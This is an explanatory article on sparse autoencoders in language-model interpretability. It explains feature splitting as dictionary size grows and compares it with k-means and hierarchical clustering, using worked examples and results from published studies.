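# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders as hierarchical clustering

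## What are a sparse autoencoder, a cluster and a cluster tree?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list called the dictionary. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Hierarchical clustering is a much older statistical technique that divides data points into groups, those groups into smaller groups, and so on down to single points.

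Sparse autoencoders can be compared to hierarchical clustering because of feature splitting. When researchers train a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary on the same network, several narrow entries often replace one broad entry, much as a large cluster divides into smaller ones. How similar the two methods are depends on whether a dictionary entry is a region in the space of the network's activity or a direction in that space that adds to other directions.

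### Activations and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A list of n numbers is also a point in a space of n dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, studied a very small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, so each activation was a list of 512 numbers. Interpreting these activations one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in this model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

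A sparse autoencoder swaps the 512 numbers for a list that is usually longer and consists mostly of zeros. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a function that turns many of the results into zeros. The second half, the decoder, builds an approximation of x out of f(x):

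x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The decoder is easier to understand as a sum. Call the columns of W_dec d₁, d₂ and so on up to d_m. Each is a vector as long as x, and

x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_m(x) d_m.

A latent is one entry of the dictionary, and the dictionary size m is the number of latents. Row i of the encoder produces latent i's value fᵢ(x) on an activation x. Column i of the decoder, dᵢ, is the latent's decoder direction, and the latent adds fᵢ(x)dᵢ to the reconstruction. The latent fires on x when fᵢ(x) is above zero, and its firing set is the set of activations on which it fires.

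Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, grows as more values in f(x) become non-zero, and λ sets its weight. In a ReLU autoencoder, σ replaces every negative number with zero and S is the L1 norm, which is then the sum of the latents' values. In a TopK autoencoder, σ keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity term.

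The L1 penalty can be lowered without making the latents any sparser. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction gives the same reconstruction at half the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

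Almost every paper on the subject reports L0, the number of latents that fire on one activation, usually averaged over many activations. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with sizes from 768 to 98,304, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Average L0 stayed between about 35 and 44 in all eight, so roughly one latent in 22 fires on a given activation in the smallest dictionary, and roughly one in 2,200 in the largest.

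Explained variance is the share of the activations' spread around their mean that the reconstruction recovers:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean‖²).

Explained variance is zero for a reconstruction that always returns the mean and one for a perfect reconstruction. It measures only how close the reconstructions are geometrically to the real activations. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with target L0s of 80 and 160. Explained variance hardly differed between the two, but when the reconstructions replaced the real activations, the language model generally performed better with the target of 160.

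### Superposition, the assumption behind the method

These equations don't guarantee that a latent will correspond to anything in the network. The hope that it will rests on an assumption about how networks store information. The assumption is that a network represents properties of its input, called features, and that each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then approximately a sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. This view also assumes that only a few features are present on any one token, and that there are more features than dimensions, which is called superposition.

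Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can learn this arrangement. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions spread out as a pentagon. This is much easier in large spaces, because the number of directions that can be at *nearly* right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n, while only n directions can be at exact right angles.

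Superposition causes interference, because directions that are not quite at right angles affect each other's readings. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU removes the two negative numbers, and the reading is exactly right. If two features are present at strength t, the same procedure identifies both but reads each as t/2. If all three are present equally, they cancel and the activation is zero, as if none were present. Superposition therefore works as long as features seldom coincide, which is also why a sparse autoencoder looks for a *sparse* explanation of each activation. Without that restriction, recovering thousands of feature values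 from 512 numbers would have no unique answer.

It is less certain how well the assumption describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Experimenters choose the features in a toy model and can look up their directions, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. Good evaluation scores don't settle whether an autoencoder has found them. Shi and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders that came close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that a latent, which the autoencoder has learned, matches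 a feature, which the network represents.

### k-means

Clustering starts from a simpler picture in which data points fall into groups and each point belongs to one of them. The best-known method, k-means, takes a number of groups k and looks for the division that minimises the total squared distance from each point to the mean of its group, its centroid. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, has four steps:

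1. Pick k starting centroids, for instance k of the data points.
2. Assign each point to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

This example runs k-means with k = 2 on eight points on a number line: a = 0, b = 1, c = 6, d = 8, e = 20, f = 23, g = 30 and h = 34. The centroids start at a and b, which is a poor choice. On the first pass, a is alone and the other seven points share a centroid, which moves to their mean, about 17.4. Now b, c and d are closer to 0 than to 17.4, so they join a. The centroids move to 3.75 and 26.75, and the algorithm stops with the groups {a, b, c, d} and {e, f, g, h}.

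Lloyd's algorithm can also stop at a poor clustering. With k = 4 and starting centroids at a, b, c and d, it stops at {a}, {b}, {c, d} and {e, f, g, h}, with a total squared distance of 124.75. The clusters {a, b}, {c, d}, {e, f} and {g, h} have a total of only 15. The algorithm always stops after finitely many steps, but *Breathing K-Means* (2020) warns that the quality of the result can vary enormously with the starting centroids.

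### Partitions, refinements and cluster trees

K-means produces a partition. *Order preserving hierarchical agglomerative clustering* (Bakkelund, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A partition of a set divides it into groups so that each point belongs to exactly one group. One partition refines another if every group in the first lies inside a single group in the second. A cluster tree is a sequence of partitions in which each refines the one before. Here, the sequence starts with one group that holds every point and ends with each point in its own group.

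The table below shows four levels of such a tree for the eight points. The last column gives explained variance, with the centroid of each point's cluster used as the point's reconstruction, so it means the same thing as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

| Groups | Partition | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h} | 0% |
| 2 | {a, b, c, d}, {e, f, g, h} | 86.3% |
| 4 | {a, b}, {c, d}, {e, f}, {g, h} | 98.8% |
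| 8 | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d}, {e}, {f}, {g}, {h} | 100% |

There are two ways to build the tree. Bottom-up (agglomerative) clustering starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. When groups have several members, the distance between two groups is commonly defined as the distance between their nearest members, the distance between their farthest members, or the average distance over all pairs with one member from each group. On the eight points, all three rules merge a with b, c with d, e with f, and g with h, then the two pairs on the left, then the two pairs on the right, and finally the two remaining groups. The rules can give different merges on messier data.

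Top-down (divisive) clustering starts with the whole set and splits it repeatedly. One way is to run k-means with k = 2 on all the points, then again within each of the two resulting clusters. Here this produces the same levels as those in the table.

Both procedures guarantee that each finer partition refines the coarser ones, because a merge never breaks up an existing group and a split only divides one. Running k-means separately for each k may not produce such refinements. For example, the best division of the points 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 into two groups is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while the best division into three is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The group {3, 4} takes one point from each of the two larger groups, so the finer partition does not refine the coarser one, and the two do not fit into one tree. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes are also usually trained separately, so any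 nesting between their latents has to be found in the data.

### Groups and amounts

A partition specifies only which group each point is in. The point d belongs to {a, b, c, d} as fully as a does, although d lies at the edge. When an activation is described by directions, it can contain a lot of one direction and a little of another, and the two contributions add up to a point that may be far from either.

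The difference matters most when properties combine freely. Suppose a layer represents twenty yes-or-no properties that can occur in any combination. Twenty directions are enough to describe every activation, but a partition that separates all the combinations needs 2²⁰ groups, a little over a million. If instead exactly one of the twenty properties holds for each token, always at the same strength, twenty groups describe the activations as well as twenty directions do, and a latent can be called a cluster without losing any information.

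A latent's decoder direction adds to those of other latents, while its encoder marks out a region. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that region exactly. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires on part of such a region, possibly in several separate pieces, because it does not fire where too many other latents have higher values. The paper also observes that people interpret a latent by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly, so in practice its label comes from a set of examples and not from a vector.

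Firing sets can overlap, unlike the groups of a partition. If the three directions in the plane serve as encoder rows with no offset, each latent fires on half of the plane, and any two of those halves share a 60-degree wedge where both latents fire. In GPT-2 Small, an average activation lies in about 40 firing sets. A point in a cluster tree also belongs to several groups, one at each level, but those groups are nested, so the smallest one determines the others. The 40 firing sets don't have to be nested.

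## What happens to latents when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues discovered feature splitting when they trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on their one-layer model and compared the results. They kept the weight of the sparsity term fixed, so the dictionaries differed mainly in size.

### From one base64 latent to three

Base64 encodes binary data, such as an image attached to an email, as a random-looking string of letters, digits and the symbols + and /. The 512-latent dictionary has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

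Together, the three latents seem to fire on the same tokens as the single one. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on single digits. The model treats digits differently, even in text this close to random, because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, would merge two neighbouring digits into one token. Another digit therefore never follows a single-digit token, and the model can use this to guess the next token slightly better. The digit latent's effect on the model's predictions fits this explanation, since it favours largely the same next tokens as the letter latent but digits much less.

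The third latent followed no obvious rule. The clue was the token ICAgICAg, which activated it particularly strongly and is base64 for six spaces. Base64 can encode any data, including ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated each latent most, only the third latent's strings contained stretches of ASCII characters. The researchers had not been looking for a distinction between base64 that encodes text and base64 that encodes other data.

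The three descriptions overlap, so they do not partition base64. Two depend on whether the token is a letter or a digit, and the third depends on whether the surrounding string encodes text. A letter in a string that encodes text therefore fits two of the three.

Splitting also explains some strange latents in small dictionaries, including ones that fire on every occurrence of one token, such as a P at the start of a word. Such a latent has no obvious use in the layer, because the model can learn which tokens tend to follow a P without it. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many P latents that fire in different contexts and have different effects on the next token. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the".

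### Linking latents across sizes

For latents about mathematics and physics, Bricken and colleagues traced the splits with a measure called masked cosine similarity. It compares the values of two latents, i and j, over many tokens. The first step uses only the tokens t on which latent i fires:

cᵢ = Σ fᵢ(t) fⱼ(t) / (√Σ fᵢ(t)² · √Σ fⱼ(t)²).

The second step computes cⱼ in the same way, using only the tokens on which latent j fires. The masked cosine similarity is the larger of the two numbers. It is 1 if the latents' values are proportional on the tokens used, and 0 if the latents never fire together.

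Suppose a broad latent fires on 100 tokens and a narrow latent fires on 10 of those 100, both always with a value of one. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 10/(√100 · √10), or about 0.32, whether computed over all tokens or only the broad latent's tokens, and it would fall further if the narrow latent were rarer. Over the narrow latent's tokens the similarity is one, so the masked similarity is one. Masking therefore makes it possible to match a latent with a much broader one that fires on all of its tokens.

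The researchers linked two latents when the measure exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph readable while still showing some of its richness. This threshold is loose enough to link two latents even when most of the narrow one's firing set lies outside the broad one's. If latents always fire with a value of one and a fraction p of the narrow latent's tokens lie inside the broad latent's firing set, the similarity over the narrow latent's tokens is √p, which reaches 0.4 when p is only 0.16.

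The 512-latent dictionary has three latents for tokens in technical writing, one of which fires on "the" in mathematical prose. These three link to latents in the larger dictionaries for narrower subjects, such as machine learning, abstract algebra and topology, and gravitation and field theory. The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", since slightly different noun phrases follow the two articles. Bricken and colleagues say the refinement is "more complex than a tree", because latents at one size may both split and merge to form the latents at the next.

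The researchers also compared the latents by their decoder directions. They pooled the directions from all three dictionaries, about 21,000 in total, and plotted them with UMAP, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close when it reduces many dimensions to two. The plot had many tight clusters, including one of base64 latents and another of Arabic-script latents. Latents for similar text therefore have decoder directions with small angles between them.

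The encoder separates such latents more than the decoder does. The three base64 latents have similar decoder directions, and their encoder rows are also similar, but less so. Each latent adds nearly the same vector when it fires, and they differ mainly in which tokens activate them.

### Do the narrower latents have different effects?

Two latents could fire on different text even if the network made no use of the difference. Bricken and colleagues therefore also looked at predictions. In a one-layer model, very little happens between this layer and the output. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the remaining weights gives a good estimate of how much the latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. These are some of the tokens that the mathematics and physics latents favour most:

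| Where the latent fires | Dictionary size | Next tokens it favours |
|---|---|---|
| "the" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| "the" in machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's predictions, so its loss doesn't reward latents for matching them. This makes the table better evidence than the firing sets alone that the finer distinctions matter to the network. But the table contains only a handful of chosen examples from a very small model, and its effects are estimated from weights rather than measured by switching latents off. Shi and colleagues looked for a causal test of a split reported in GPT-2 Small and found no study showing that the narrower latents have distinct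 roles.

Shi and colleagues also describe a case where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary of two latents. This can happen even if the data have no finer levels of structure, so splitting alone does not prove that the network's features come in broad and narrow versions.

Bricken and colleagues had a reason to think some of the narrow latents are real features of the network. If the model represented "the" and physics as two separate directions, its prediction after "the" in a physics text would add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. A single direction for "the" in physics texts allows a sharper prediction. They also considered that the sparsity penalty might have fused two separate features into one latent, and thought both explanations might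 be partly right.

### Splitting in larger models

The largest dictionaries with published examples of splitting come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, on activations from halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents fire on a token. The smallest dictionary has a latent for San Francisco, which splits into two latents in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. These latents have directions close to the original's and more specific meanings. The largest dictionary also has latents for particular places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio.

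Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. By that standard, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, leaving roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million working latents. The number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast, from one to two to eleven, so their share of the working dictionary hardly changed. This is a single example that the researchers chose, and other latents may not split at that rate. Some latents in the larger dictionaries, including a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest.

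How narrow the latents become seems to depend on how often a concept occurs. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latents. A dictionary had a better than even chance of having a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reached slightly less than 1 divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion working latents. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.

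Reports from 2026 cover smaller dictionaries, and the evidence is mixed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared different sizes of transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. It counted how many latents in one transcoder had more than one match in another, where a match means that the decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5. Multiple matches in larger versions were more common for transcoders than for a method that decomposes the network's weights. He and colleagues found that, on attention outputs, their dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved Qwen3's performance less consistently than those of 16,000. They suggest splitting as a possible reason, but they did not trace any latent from one size to the other.

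*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line, provides a counterexample. Dictionaries of three sizes produced counting latents that fire over very similar ranges. There was still some splitting, as three latents fired between roughly 20 and 45 characters, one on lines of any width, one mostly on long lines and one mostly near the end of the line.

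### The "true features" conjecture

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an idealised set of features, which they called the "true features". In their account, these features form groups with similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. A dictionary too small to give every feature a latent covers each group with a few broad latents. These latents summarise the true features, and a larger dictionary gives a more detailed summary. If so, choosing the right dictionary size matters less than it might seem, since a small dictionary still describes the features correctly, though in less detail.

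As an alternative, they considered that some features might be continuous families of directions rather than finite sets. Splitting could then go on indefinitely, and there might be no correct number of features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the conjecture more precise in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list. They prove that a dictionary of m latents recovers the most common features on the list if the number of latents allowed per activation is right and the features vary independently enough. A feature is certain to be among those recovered if it occurs more often, by some constant factor, than all the features ranked below m combined. On this theory, a small dictionary contains the most common features, whereas Bricken and colleagues expected a coarser version of the whole list. Many of the small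 dictionary's latents should therefore appear unchanged in every larger dictionary.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted a latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary as persistent if each of the five larger dictionaries had a latent whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 73% of latents passed for one model and 69% for the other. A narrow latent that points almost the same way as its broad predecessor could also count as a match. They therefore also tried requiring a correlation of 0.7 between the latents' values instead, which is harder for a narrow latent to reach because, if both latents are rare and fire at constant strength, the narrow one must fire on about half of the inputs that activate the broad one. Under this test, 60% and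 66% still passed. Most latents in these dictionaries therefore did not simply break up, although many of the remaining third or so may have split.

Peng and colleagues also found latents that split and later returned. In a 512-latent dictionary, one latent fired on at least 88% of the inputs beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent still fired on all the "ah" inputs but on only 24% to 39% of the others, which had gained latents of their own. In the largest dictionaries, a general latent for the letter "a" reappeared. The larger dictionaries also allowed 128 latents to fire per text, compared with 32 for the small ones. When the small dictionaries were allowed 128 as well, the drop in firing disappeared. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few latents to fire at once.

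Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about where growth leads. With the L1 penalty and enough latents, splitting continues until an optimal dictionary has one latent for every activation, except that activations in exactly the same direction from the decoder's offset share one. This happens because a single latent pointing straight at an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two latents that add up to it. An unlimited dictionary would therefore list the data rather than an idealised set of features. Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Bricken and colleagues' largest had 131,072 latents for 8 billion activations.

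The two results are compatible because they concern different training objectives. Peng and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, which do not penalise a second latent as long as no more than k are active. With an L1 penalty, the outcome may depend on the penalty's weight. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a test on a network of 64 neurons trained on three small logical tasks, which limit how many meaningful features there can be. As the dictionary grew from half to sixteen times the number of neurons, the feature count levelled off with an adequate penalty but kept growing with a very weak one. Too little pressure towards sparsity therefore led to splitting in this test, whereas Peng and colleagues attribute splitting to too much. The networks are too different to say which result is more typical.

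### Clusters of latents and clusters of activations

Bricken and colleagues already use some of the language of clustering. They describe dictionaries as coarser or finer, and broad latents as covering roughly the same territory as the narrow ones. The word "territory" fits firing sets because they are regions of activation space, so one can compare the tokens that activate the three base64 latents with those that activated the single one.

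Each point on their map is a latent, so a cluster there is a group of latents with similar decoder directions, whereas a k-means cluster is a group of activations. A dictionary could have many base64 latents close together on the map even if there were only a gradual transition between base64 activations and the rest.

The values of latents and the way their effects add up have no equivalent in a partition. Merging has no equivalent either, because groups in a cluster tree never merge as the partition becomes finer.

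Peng and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with k-means by running k-means with increasing numbers of clusters. The clusters only became smaller, as they must on average when every point belongs to exactly one cluster. The larger dictionaries, however, kept about as many broad latents as the smaller ones and added a long tail of rare ones. This is possible because several latents can fire on the same text. In the largest dictionary, a text about hash browns can activate one latent for food, another for potatoes and a third for hash browns.

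## When is a sparse autoencoder a clustering algorithm?

A sparse autoencoder can use several latents at once, so a text about hash browns can activate three. If the autoencoder could use only one, the dictionary would divide the activations into groups, one per latent, as k-means does. These groups could still differ from those of k-means, because a latent's value can vary.

In k-means, k is the number of clusters, but in a TopK autoencoder it is the number of latents that fire on one activation. Below, k has only the second meaning, and m is the number of clusters or latents.

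### k-means as a dictionary with one active entry

K-means replaces each point with the centroid of its cluster. The centroids μ₁ to μ_m can therefore serve as a dictionary, and the code for a point is a list of m numbers with a 1 for its cluster and zeros elsewhere. The sum of the dictionary entries, weighted by this code, is the point's centroid, and k-means minimises the total squared error of these reconstructions. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) calls this an extreme case of sparse coding, because each point can use only one entry and its coefficient must be 1.

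Lloyd's algorithm chooses the entry by comparing distances, whereas an encoder multiplies the activation by a row of weights and adds an offset. An encoder can make the same choice. The squared distance to a centroid is

‖x − μᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2μᵢ·x + ‖μᵢ‖².

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every centroid, so the nearest centroid is the one with the highest score

sᵢ(x) = μᵢ·x − ‖μᵢ‖²/2.

If a linear encoder has row μᵢ and offset −‖μᵢ‖²/2 for each centroid μᵢ, then keeping only the highest score (a top-1 rule) assigns each point to its nearest centroid.

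The four clusters on the number line have centroids at 0.5, 7, 21.5 and 32. For the point d = 8, the scores are 3.875, 31.5, −59.125 and −256, so d joins the cluster at 7. Without the offsets, the scores would be 4, 56, 172 and 256, and d would join the cluster at 32, the farthest away.

TopK autoencoders also usually apply a ReLU, which removes negative scores. A score is positive only if the point is closer to that centroid than to the origin, so the ReLU has the same effect as an extra centroid at the origin. The point a = 0 has four negative scores, so no latent fires on it.

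A trained autoencoder learns its offsets, which may not equal −‖μᵢ‖²/2. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) analyzes other offsets. If the offset is (αᵢ − ‖μᵢ‖²)/2, a point x goes to the latent with the smallest ‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ. When all the αᵢ are equal, this is the nearest-centroid rule. Increasing a latent's αᵢ enlarges its region, but the boundaries between regions stay flat. These regions form a power diagram, and every top-1 encoder produces one if no ReLU intervenes. The diagram's "centroids" are the encoder's rows, which need not be the means of the points in their regions.

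### What changes when the coefficient can vary

K-means fixes the coefficient at 1. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 uses the winning score itself as the latent's value, so the coefficient differs from one activation to the next. For a decoder direction d of length one and a coefficient c, the squared error is

‖x − cd‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c(d·x) + c².

This is smallest when c = d·x, or when c = 0 if d·x is negative, since latents cannot have negative values. The smallest possible error is therefore

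‖x‖² − max(0, d·x)².

The best latent is the one with the largest d·x, which is the length of x times the cosine of the angle between x and d. The length of x is the same for every latent, so only the angle matters. This rule therefore groups points by direction, whereas k-means groups them by position. An encoder whose rows equal the decoder directions, with no offsets, selects this latent and also computes the right coefficient. In signal processing, this method is called gain-shape vector quantisation, where the gain is the coefficient and the shape is the direction.

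The three points (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to show the difference. With two dictionary entries and no offsets, two of the points must share an entry. The table gives the lowest total squared error for each way of sharing.

| Points that share an entry | k-means | Top-1 autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (3, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 5 | 1 |

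K-means groups (1, 0) with (0, 1) because they are the closest pair. Their centroid is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. The autoencoder groups (1, 0) with (3, 0) because scaling the direction (1, 0) by coefficients of 1 and 3 reproduces both points exactly.

A property that occurs at many strengths therefore needs only one latent, while k-means may use several centroids for it. But if (1, 0) and (3, 0) were the centres of two groups with different meanings, one latent would still reconstruct both groups well, so training would do little to separate them. Only the latent's value would distinguish the groups.

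The grouping also depends on the decoder's offset, because directions are measured from it. If the offset were (0, 1), the point there would need no latent, and the other two points could have one each. The two rules give the same assignments if all the points have the same length and k-means is restricted to centroids of equal length, because ‖x‖² and ‖μᵢ‖² are then constant and only μᵢ·x varies.

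Some methods also allow negative coefficients. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) describes a "signed K-means" that assigns each point to the dictionary entry with the largest response in absolute value, so x and −x fall into the same group. A sparse autoencoder needs two latents to represent these opposite directions.

### Recovering visible clusters in the plane

A set of toy experiments tested whether top-1 autoencoders could find clusters that are obvious to the eye. The simplest dataset had five round clusters, centred at (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 10) and (7, 5). Directions separate these clusters poorly because (7, 5) and (10, 10) are less than ten degrees apart as seen from the origin, and the cluster at the origin has no direction of its own.

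The experiments therefore used 100 data points as anchors and replaced the two coordinates of every other point with its closeness to each anchor, a number that falls from one towards zero with distance. Two points in the same cluster are close to the same anchors, so their lists of 100 numbers point in similar directions. Points in distant clusters have lists that are nearly at right angles. This turns a difference in position into a difference in direction, which a top-1 autoencoder can use.

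With as many latents as clusters, the typical run classified the five clusters and ten randomly placed oval clusters almost perfectly. It did worse on a grid of 18 clusters and on shapes like lollipops, where it separated the heads from the sticks but put the boundary in the wrong place. Three changes together produced good results on the grid: extending the reach of each anchor's influence, using 1,000 anchors, and assigning points by the decoder's weights rather than the encoder's.

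These experiments show that a top-1 autoencoder can act as a clustering algorithm, but not that it is a good one. They didn't compare it with standard clustering on the same 100 numbers, so the results may be due mostly to the anchors. The experimenter also knew the right number of latents in advance. Inferring that number from the point where reconstruction stopped improving worked only for the five simple clusters.

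### From k-means to several active entries

Researchers in signal processing studied the step from one active entry to several long before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein designed K-SVD as a direct generalisation of k-means. It looks for a dictionary that can reconstruct each signal from at most T entries, and like Lloyd's algorithm it alternates between two steps:

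1. Keep the dictionary fixed and find a good combination of at most T entries for each signal. Finding the best combination is computationally infeasible in general, so K-SVD uses an approximate method, such as adding one entry at a time.
2. Update the entries one by one. For each entry, take the signals that use it and subtract what the other entries contribute. Then find the direction and the coefficients that best reproduce the remainder, using a standard matrix technique called singular value decomposition (SVD).

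When T = 1, each signal uses only one dictionary entry, so K-SVD has no contributions from other entries to subtract before updating it. The new entry is the direction that best fits the signals in its group, which makes the algorithm gain-shape vector quantisation. If the coefficients must also equal 1, the best entry is the mean of the group, and K-SVD becomes k-means.

With larger T, an entry has to fit what is left of each signal after the other active entries have made their contributions, so changing one entry can change what the others should be. A k-means centroid, by contrast, depends only on the points assigned to it. This is one reason the examples on which a latent fires may not be enough to determine its decoder direction, even if their average is known exactly.

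A companion paper, *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, tested the method on 1,000 artificial signals. The signals had 20 dimensions, and each combined seven entries from a random dictionary of 30. When the noise was low, K-SVD recovered between 94% and 100% of the entries. There are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven entries from 30, so grouping the signals by which seven entries they used would have produced almost as many groups as signals, even though 30 directions were enough to describe them all.

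The two approaches can also be combined. *Dictionary Learning for Robotic Grasp Recognition and Detection* (2016) ran k-means on image patches, rescaled the centroids to length one and used them as dictionary entries, following earlier work that found centroids make good entries. Aharon and colleagues also suggested a tree-based version of K-SVD in which the dictionary grows during training, but left it for future work.

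Sparse autoencoders replace K-SVD's first step with an encoder. This is much faster, because the encoder uses one matrix multiplication and a simple rule instead of a separate search for every activation. But the encoder can only produce combinations of latents that its rule allows, which limits the shapes of the latents' firing sets.

### Half-spaces and cells

A ReLU latent fires on every input on one side of a flat boundary, so its firing set is a half-space. The other latents don't affect this set, which is why firing sets can overlap.

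The *combination* of active latents does define a partition. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* distinguishes the firing set of one latent from the set of activations that share the same on/off state for every latent, here called a cell. Each activation lies in exactly one cell, and a latent's firing set is the union of the cells where that latent is on.

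For example, when three latents have directions 120 degrees apart in the plane, the boundaries of their firing sets divide the plane into six cells of 60 degrees. Exactly one latent fires in each of three cells, and two fire in each of the others. Under a top-1 rule, only one latent fires at each point, so there are three cells of 120 degrees.

In a TopK autoencoder, each choice of k latents out of m can have its own cell, so there are up to

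C(m, k) = m! / (k!(m − k)!)

cells. For 15 latents and k = 3 the limit is 455. For 768 latents and k = 40, it is about 10⁶⁷, so almost all the possible cells must be empty in any real dataset. If cells are the clusters, a large dictionary has far too many of them for each one to be a useful group. If firing sets are the clusters, they are not a partition.

The cells may still carry information that single latents don't. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls an activation's set of active latents its signature, and reports preliminary evidence from clustering text sequences that signatures are a meaningful unit of analysis.

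The cells of a TopK encoder also differ from k-means clusters in that their centres can't be placed independently. Budd and colleagues proved that these cells form a power diagram in which each cell's centre is the average of the encoder rows of its k latents. With four latents and k = 2, there are six centres, one for each pair of latents. The midpoint between the centres for pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) must then be the same as the midpoint between the centres for pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4).

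Within a cell, a TopK autoencoder's reconstruction can vary along k directions, while k-means returns a single fixed point. The autoencoder should therefore be more accurate than k-means with the same cells. The most accurate method of this kind would give each cell its own mean and its own directions of greatest variation, found by principal component analysis (PCA). Budd and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 points drawn from three clusters in the plane. The autoencoder consistently had a lower error than k-means, but a higher error than k-means with an extra PCA direction for each cluster.

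The cells of a sparse autoencoder have to share decoder directions, which makes the autoencoder less accurate but easier to interpret. A latent adds the same direction in every cell where it fires, so one description of the latent can apply to all of them. A clustering lacks this sharing. In mixtures of factor analysers, a family of statistical models, each cluster has its own directions, so a value of 2 in one cluster has no connection to a value of 2 in another.

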